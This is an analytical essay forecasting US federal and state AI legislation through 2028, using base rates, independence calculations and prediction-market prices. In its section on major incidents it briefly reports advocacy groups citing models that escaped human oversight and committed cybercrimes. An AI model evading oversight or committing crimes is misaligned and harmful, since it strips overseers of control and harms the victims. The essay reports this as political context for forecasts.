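Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Smith expects that the election could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. The president will still be a Republican, and the filibuster will remain. The table gives rough estimates for the end of 2028.

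| Federal law | From the formulas | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One named ban on a harmful use of AI | 25–38% | 30% |
| At least one such ban | – | 55% |
| Transparency and incident reports for frontier developers | 25% | 25% |
| Government power to block a model | 11% | 10% |

**Narrow harms.** These proposals include a ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements and safety rules for children's chatbots. The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed with the support of the largest platforms, and a similar bill with that support would have about a 38 percent chance of passing. But House leaders stopped the broader Kids Online Safety Act in 2024, so not every bill about protecting children attracts the same allies. An estimate of 30 percent for any one proposal lies between the neutral and favorable cases. If three such proposals were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.7³, or 66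 percent. The estimate is lower, at 55 percent, because the same leaders control the schedule for all three.

**Transparency and incident reports.** The largest developers already have to publish safety plans in California and have promised the White House they will hire auditors, so a federal duty would cost them little. That is a reason to forecast more than 25 percent. But the 43 percent rate includes policies that an agency or a president could adopt alone, and this one needs a statute. The dispute over preemption has also blocked bipartisan privacy bills. These considerations roughly cancel out.

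Early signs of agreement can also mislead. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. But in early December, Hashim and colleagues described the SAFE AI Act, a House draft, as the only bipartisan bill among the three serious ones.

**Power to block a model.** Public support is lower here, with about 65 percent of likely voters wanting required review instead of voluntary review. A straight line through the Gilens data gives a proposal with that much support a 37 percent chance of adoption within four years. Strong opposition lowers that to 20 percent, or 11 percent within two years. Companies may not oppose every version, and more than a dozen groups have asked the Senate for binding standards. If the companies and these groups canceled each other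 out, the two-year chance would be about 20 percent. But Hashim warned that passing Anthropic's weaker draft could forestall stronger rules. The president also wants a light standard, and supporters don't have the two thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Because of these obstacles, the forecast is 10 percent.

### Chances across many states

Supporters in the states need only one success to claim a new law. If *n* states each have the same chance *p* of passing a law, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is

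1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose that ten states without a frontier safety law each have an independent 10 percent chance of passing one by the end of 2028. That is below the 15 percent pass rate for state AI bills that put duties on companies. The chance that none of them passes one is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, so the chance of at least one new law is 65 percent.

States' decisions are linked. The White House can press many Republican legislatures at once, as it pressed Utah's, and an alarming incident can move all of them the other way. Suppose conditions are equally likely to be good or bad for AI laws, and each state has an 18 percent chance of acting in good conditions and a 2 percent chance in bad ones, so the average is still 10 percent. At least one state then acts 86 percent of the time in good conditions and 18 percent in bad ones, or 52 percent overall. The expected number of new laws is still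 one, but shared causes make it more likely that no state acts and that several do.

Neighbors strengthen this pattern if AI laws spread as smoking restrictions did, because a first success in a region makes the next one likelier.

Congress could still override state laws. About a quarter of the changes the public opposed became federal policy within four years, which the time formula converts to 13 percent within two years. The president's support for preemption is a reason to raise that estimate, and a Democratic Congress would be a reason to lower it. If it stays at 13 percent, the chance that a new state passes a frontier law and Congress leaves it alone is 0.52 × 0.87, or 45 percent.

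Carnegie California found that Congress does not typically displace state law without a federal replacement, which suggests that an override of state AI laws would come with federal rules. It also found that the major preemption laws were usually bipartisan. It argues that a deal is most likely when an industry fears the growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule, and before state regulation has become entrenched. AI may be close to that point. The three state laws on frontier developers already differ, but so far they don't require companies to do incompatible things.

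LawAI, a legal research institute, judged in its analysis of preemption that no deal was the most likely outcome, because of the filibuster, polarization and the difficulty of finding terms that industry and the other interest groups would all accept. It also thought, correctly, that a moratorium was unlikely to get into the 2025 defense bill.

State laws can also lose force without a statute. State of AI predicted that the president would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would strike the order down. The order issued in December 2025 relies on lawsuits instead, so judges will decide its effect case by case. The 45 percent figure does not include this risk.

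### What outside forecasters expected

Several forecasting sites have asked whether Congress would regulate AI, and how they define regulation matters as much as the probabilities they report. One of the most carefully defined questions is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*, which covered the period before January 1, 2026. To count, a law had to name AI, go beyond general technology rules and create binding requirements, such as safety standards or banned uses. Research funding, study committees and executive orders did not count. The question's background also treated the TAKE IT DOWN Act as a rule on published content, not on AI systems.

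The crowd's final forecast was 1 percent, and no such law passed. According to one participant's page in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, the consensus had been about 4 percent at the start of May 2025. The absence of a law is only weak evidence that 1 percent was a better forecast than the 13 percent that the time formula gives for a year. That outcome was 99 percent likely under the crowd's forecast and 87 percent likely under the formula's, a ratio of only 1.14.

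Other forecasts for 2025 agreed. Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* priced the event at 1 cent on the dollar in the last weeks of the year, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act did not count. Polymarket, a market where people bet with cryptocurrency, settled its version as "no", according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*. These successes are not independent, because the sites were all forecasting the same event.

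Samuel Hammond made the best-known forecast in the other direction. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?* (2023), he staked $800 to win $400 that Congress would enact major AI regulation by January 10, 2025. A bettor breaks even at those odds with a 67 percent chance of winning. Hammond wrote more cautiously in the essay that the chance might not be high in absolute terms. Congress had passed no law regulating AI developers by the deadline.

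Hammond argued that base rates mislead because Congress does nothing for long periods and then moves suddenly. In March 2020 it passed the $2.2 trillion CARES Act two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. He thought AI would produce a similar moment within 12 to 18 months and that leaders would then drop their other plans. He also noted that companies were asking for regulation and that the annual defense bill could carry AI provisions.

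He was right about the defense bill, but the sudden moment did not come in time. The 43 percent rate already includes some crises, because Congress responded to several between 1981 and 2002. Adding the full effect of a possible crisis to that rate would count it twice.

The bet also shows a weakness in the 43 percent rate. Over Hammond's 17 months, that rate implies an 18 percent chance that any one popular proposal passes. The terms covered several policy areas, from data rights to the training of large models. Five independent proposals at 18 percent would have given a 63 percent chance that at least one passed, close to Hammond's break-even point. Either the AI proposals shared the same obstacles or the rate was too high for them, and either is a reason to treat the estimates above as generous.

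### Questions about 2026 and later

Forecasts for 2026 were higher than those for 2025, but the two sets measure different things. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 21 percent in July 2026, with 820 volunteers contributing. A copy of the question on Manifold, which uses play money, had been at 26 percent in the spring. A "yes" required a new duty on private AI companies, such as risk assessments or incident reports, meant to prevent serious harm. An executive order could settle the question without Congress, but the president's June order and the September accord both relied on voluntary action.

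Betting markets used narrower terms. Kalshi, a federally regulated exchange, has a contract called *AILEGISLATION* that pays out only if a new law bans products built on large language models, limits how companies train them, prevents certain uses of them or restricts foreign trade in them. A law that required only safety plans and incident reports would not trigger a payout, although it might be the most likely law on frontier AI. A ban on some chatbots for children probably would trigger one.

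Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* showed the Kalshi contract at 32 percent in March. In early June, ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* listed a similar Polymarket question at 9 percent. Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* gives almost the same list of restrictions. If the chance of enactment were the same each month, the shorter time left would have lowered 32 percent to about 25. The rest of the gap could come from news, small differences in the two markets' rules, or thin trading. Fewer than 600 people had traded the Polymarket question, for a total of less than $100,000.

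Metaculus also has a longer-term question on whether a federal law, regulation or executive order will mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029. The forecast was 35 percent around September 2025 (Metaculus, *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI*, 2025) and 25 percent about two months later (Metaculus, *If Trump is elected president in 2024*, 2025). Spread evenly over the period, 25 percent is about 16 percent for 2027 and 2028 together, between the estimates above for transparency rules and for the power to block a model. The comparison is loose because the Metaculus forecast predates the AI incidents of 2026 and also counts action by the president or an agency.

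Manifold's questions about particular kinds of law produced a similar ranking. In October 2025, its *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* gave these chances of passage before January 3, 2027.

| Kind of federal law | Chance |
|---|---|
| Restrictions on deepfakes of real people | 43% |
| Different rules for different risk categories | 29% |
| More liability for harm caused by AI | 23% |
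| Limits on training with copyrighted material | 20% |
| Restrictions on models above a certain size | 13% |

Only 21 people had traded, but the order fits the record. Narrow harms came first and direct limits on the largest models came last.

Other Manifold figures are much harder to believe. Around early 2026, Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* listed an 82 percent chance that the United States would have testing requirements for frontier models by 2028, 83 percent for incident reporting and 49 percent for a licensing system. It also gave a 23 percent chance of any federal AI safety statute or order in 2026. If testing requirements would count as such a statute or order, these figures imply that, should none arrive in 2026, the chance of getting them by 2028 would still be about 77 percent, several times any base rate. Loose wording may explain part of this,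 since a trader could count state laws as requirements in the United States.

The odds of preemption fell as the congressional session went on. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 38 percent in November 2025, when Republican leaders were trying to add preemption to the defense bill, and at 24 percent by about March 2026. Its definition of preemption was broad and included penalties for states that regulate. Even so, 24 percent was probably too high, since fewer than 15 people had traded and no preemption law had passed by late November.

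Forecasters have a shorter record on state laws. Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) asked whether New York's bill would become law before February 7, 2026. The legislature had passed it in June 2025, so only the governor's decision remained. At one point the crowd gave it a 59 percent chance, up 28 points in a day, and the governor signed a weaker version in December. The signature counted as a "yes" regardless of how much the governor had removed. For a bill that late in the process, news about negotiations is a much better guide than a base rate for all popular proposals.

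### A major incident or a must-pass bill

The two-year estimates are averages over years with a dramatic event and years without one. They should change a lot once forecasters know which kind of year it is.

A must-pass bill would change the odds for transparency rules most. Congress has to pass its annual defense bill and its spending bills, so a provision inside one needs no separate floor time, and opponents must block the whole bill to stop it. The first general AI law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, became law this way on January 1, 2021. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that leaders put transparency rules into such a bill during the next Congress, a 65 percent chance that the rules pass if they do, and an 8 percent chance if they don't. The total is

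0.30 × 0.65 + 0.70 × 0.08 = 0.25

This matches the earlier estimate. If both chambers' defense bills contained the rules, the forecast should rise to about 65 percent. If the last defense bill of 2028 passed without them, it should fall to 8 percent or less. A defense bill containing the rules could also preempt state laws in exchange for industry support, so the chance of losing stronger state laws would rise too.

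A major incident, such as an AI system causing deaths or billions of dollars in damage, would most affect the chance that the power to block a model becomes law. Congress passed no background check law after the Newtown shooting, but it passed a narrower law within weeks of the shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde. The ChoicePoint data breach led to many state laws but no general federal one. One federal law after three such events suggests a chance of roughly 30 percent, though three cases can't support a precise figure. If the chance of a major AI incident by the end of 2028 is 20 percent, and the blocking power has a 5 percent chance without one, its overall chance is 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 10 percent.

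Smaller incidents have already moved individual legislators. Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democratic partner for a bill that preempted state laws. LawAI reports that Trahan said she joined him because of the announcement of the cybersecurity capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. In September the groups that signed the ARI letter cited a summer of incidents involving multiple AI agents, whistleblowers, and models that had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. Stronger bills and a voluntary accord followed that autumn, but no statute had passed by early December.

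A major incident would probably change state law faster than federal law, as the ChoicePoint breach did. In the ten-state example, an incident that created good conditions everywhere would raise the chance of at least one new frontier law from 52 to 86 percent.
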